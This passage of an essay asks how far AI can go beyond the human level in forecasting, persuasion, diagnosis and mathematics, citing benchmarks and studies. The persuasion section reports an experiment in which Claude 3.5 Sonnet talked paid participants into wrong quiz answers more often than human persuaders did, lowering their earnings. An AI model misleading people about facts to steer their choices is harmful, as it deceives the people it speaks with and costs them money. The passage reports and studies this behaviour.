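The first part is error that no forecaster can avoid, and only the second depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Because a ten-point mistake adds only 0.01 to the average score, it takes many questions to tell good forecasters apart.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster can expect to beat a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on this scale, because market prices are already well calibrated. Because the scale averages squared errors, even an advantage of 0.01 means that prices are typically about 10 percentage points away from the better forecast, and 0.03 means about 17, which would matter to someone deciding whether to insure against a war.

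The true chance also depends on what a forecaster can know. A careful reader of polls might give a candidate a 70% chance of winning, while someone who understood the voters much better might give the same candidate 95%. We can't tell from the result how much of the uncertainty a better forecaster could have removed.

The forecasting website Metaculus has run the best head-to-head tests. Its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the results. In the spring of 2026, for example, Metaculus had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and the professionals answer a subset. The comparison uses logarithms instead of squares. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures:

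| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the latest season is negligible. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time. But the test is not very precise. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of its own and other research, gives a margin of about 9 points either way for the second quarter of 2025. If the margin is still about that size, either team could be several points better than the other. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

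ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, gives a similar result. It compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier article *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead over the best language models at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

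Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and seldom updated their forecasts. It also mentions that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objections are fair. The Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

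The copying problem affects people too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had seen. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that little room for improvement remains, at least on questions where a market price already reflects what people know. However, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus but improved on it when the two were combined, so the consensus had left out some useful information.

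Matching people at forecasting does not show how accurate forecasts can get. Alexander tried to estimate the limit in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a reply to a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues. The study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Alexander answers that leagues deliberately match their teams so nobody can be sure who will win. In that study, the best forecasts improved on guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points, but Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13 on their mostly geopolitical questions.

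Alexander then makes three guesses about the best possible forecaster, including one based on the three-pawn handicap in chess. If a market run by excellent human forecasters gave a 50% chance to events that later happened, the best possible forecaster would on average have given them 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. Alexander did some of the conversions roughly, with help from AI, and he admits that the real limits could be quite different. But his figures are a reasonable illustration of moderate room for improvement over excellent human forecasters. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

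Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has survived so far. Two seasons of scores near zero would fit either an AI limit near the human level or continuing progress past it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives a reason to expect further progress. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every step on data where a person would have to guess. He also lists flaws that look easy to fix, such as trouble reading some web pages.

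The human standard is also changing. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an experiment with 991 people found that an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Professionals can use AI too, so some of the human skill shown in the table may come from machines.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it tests a weaker claim than theirs. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political views. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no clear advantage. In chess, a 64% score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points.

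People lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, however. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would be no better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, quotes their complaint that even in tests where participants stood to lose something, the loss was small, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

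Another 2025 experiment comes closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader chatted with them and argued for a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus for succeeding. People went along with Claude about 68% of the time and with humans about 60%. Claude was also better at talking them into wrong answers, which lowered their earnings. So an AI got people to act against their interests more often than other people did, but only by misleading them about facts. Neither experiment tested whether an AI could persuade people to make a sacrifice knowingly, which is harder.

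Both experiments used models that are now old, and a lead of eight percentage points over ordinary people, even motivated ones, does not show how AI would compare with a skilled negotiator or a con artist. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the prediction about persuasion "already being falsified", but that claim is premature for actions that people know are against their own interests.

### Diagnosis

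Medicine is harder to reconcile with the view that people are near the limit. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a study, published in *Science*, of the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. The physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

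These results bear on Narayanan's remark about doctors. Each case had a known answer, so medical science already contained enough knowledge to reach it. The physicians made errors in 64% of the hard cases and the system in 17%, so most of the physicians' errors were not irreducible. They lacked the ability to apply the right knowledge to each patient, and a machine can be much better at this.

But a generalist is not the best human diagnostician. Hospitals would send many of these patients to a specialist, and a panel of specialists might close much of the gap. Journals also tend to publish unusual cases that somebody eventually solved, which leaves out patients whose illness no one can identify. The study therefore shows that diagnosis can be much better than an ordinary physician's, but shows less clearly that it can be much better than the best that medicine can do.

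*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar point about predicting the shapes of proteins. Accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%, so people had been near the limit of their methods, not an irreducible limit. That is correct, although earlier computer programs, not unaided people, had achieved the 40%.

### Mathematics and algorithms

Chance does not limit accuracy in mathematics, so it is a good place to look for room above human performance. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system solved nine for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. However, mathematicians had already solved all ten, so the test could not show that AI can do anything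 people can't.

Open problems can show more. One is how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers). The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of human work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected that it could go down to 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains two AI-generated results from OpenAI: a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and a proof that no method can have a lower one.

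The room for improvement on a task is rarely known this exactly. The school method's exponent is 0.75 higher than the best possible one. People closed 0.63 of that gap, or 84%, and AI closed the rest. Ignoring constant factors, human work cut the number of steps for matrices with 10,000 rows by a factor of about 330, and the AI's method cut it by another factor of 3. By this measure people were fairly close to the limit, which no superintelligence can pass. Yet the best specialists had spent decades looking for what AI found in 2026. A small remaining gap can therefore be very hard to close, and closing it may take far more ability than one would expect from its size.

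Other improvements were numerically smaller. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published a proof that an Anthropic model had produced and they had simplified and strengthened. One part concerns finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers. Researchers had assumed that the running time must grow essentially as *n*², but the proof lowers the exponent to 1.9992. With a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps. A programmer would not notice the difference, but theorists care because the assumption was false and many other results relied on it.

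Results like these, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, show that machines can now go beyond what mathematicians had achieved. They don't show how much further machines will go, since there is no list of all the mathematics that a mind could discover. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that mathematics belongs with chess among their exceptions. That concession would weaken their argument more if many other tasks also consist of solving a hard problem with a definite answer. Designing a drug and finding a flaw in software partly fit that description, but winning an election mostly doesn't.

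### Which tasks people compare

An average of these cases would be misleading because the tasks aren't a random sample. Alexander had wondered why ways of thinking as different as a computer's fast search and a person's good judgment so often turned out about equally strong. One of his readers, alexsloat, answered on Slate Star Codex that we only hold contests where both sides have a chance. Nobody organizes one for adding up spreadsheets or charming donors at a political dinner.

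Leaving spreadsheets out of the comparison understates machines' lead over humans, because their lead in arithmetic is far larger than the whole range of human ability, while leaving out the political dinner overstates it. Contests are also common for tasks that can be scored automatically, and those are the tasks on which developers can most easily train a machine. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result, but nobody can rerun an election that many times to train a machine.

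Forecasting tournaments select their questions too. Organizers leave out questions that everybody would get right and questions about the distant future, which take too long to score. A machine that understood economics far better than anyone alive might show it mainly in 30-year forecasts. So the parity on Metaculus is good evidence about forecasting the next few months and much weaker evidence about long-range planning.

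### From better scores to power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the thing to worry about is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Chess supports the objection, because it shows that people with AI stay ahead of AI only as long as they contribute something it lacks. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a program, which for years were said to beat the strongest programs playing alone. By about 2013, the human no longer added anything.

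Their claim that a test score may reveal little about practical usefulness is better supported. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Lawyers do much more than answer exam questions, so the result was little evidence of whether it could practice law. Playing chess perfectly would give a machine no power outside chess, and a correct diagnosis does not help a patient whose disease has no treatment.

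A small advantage can also be worth a lot if a machine can use it repeatedly. Suppose an AI is right on 54% of even bets and stakes 8% of its money each time. Its money typically doubles after about 216 bets and grows a thousandfold after about 2,160. A person who needs hours to study each bet would take years to place that many, while a program could follow hundreds of markets every week. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

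Alexander asked whether the founder's AI could multiply its money by the same factor again, to over $100 billion. The founder said it couldn't, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest.
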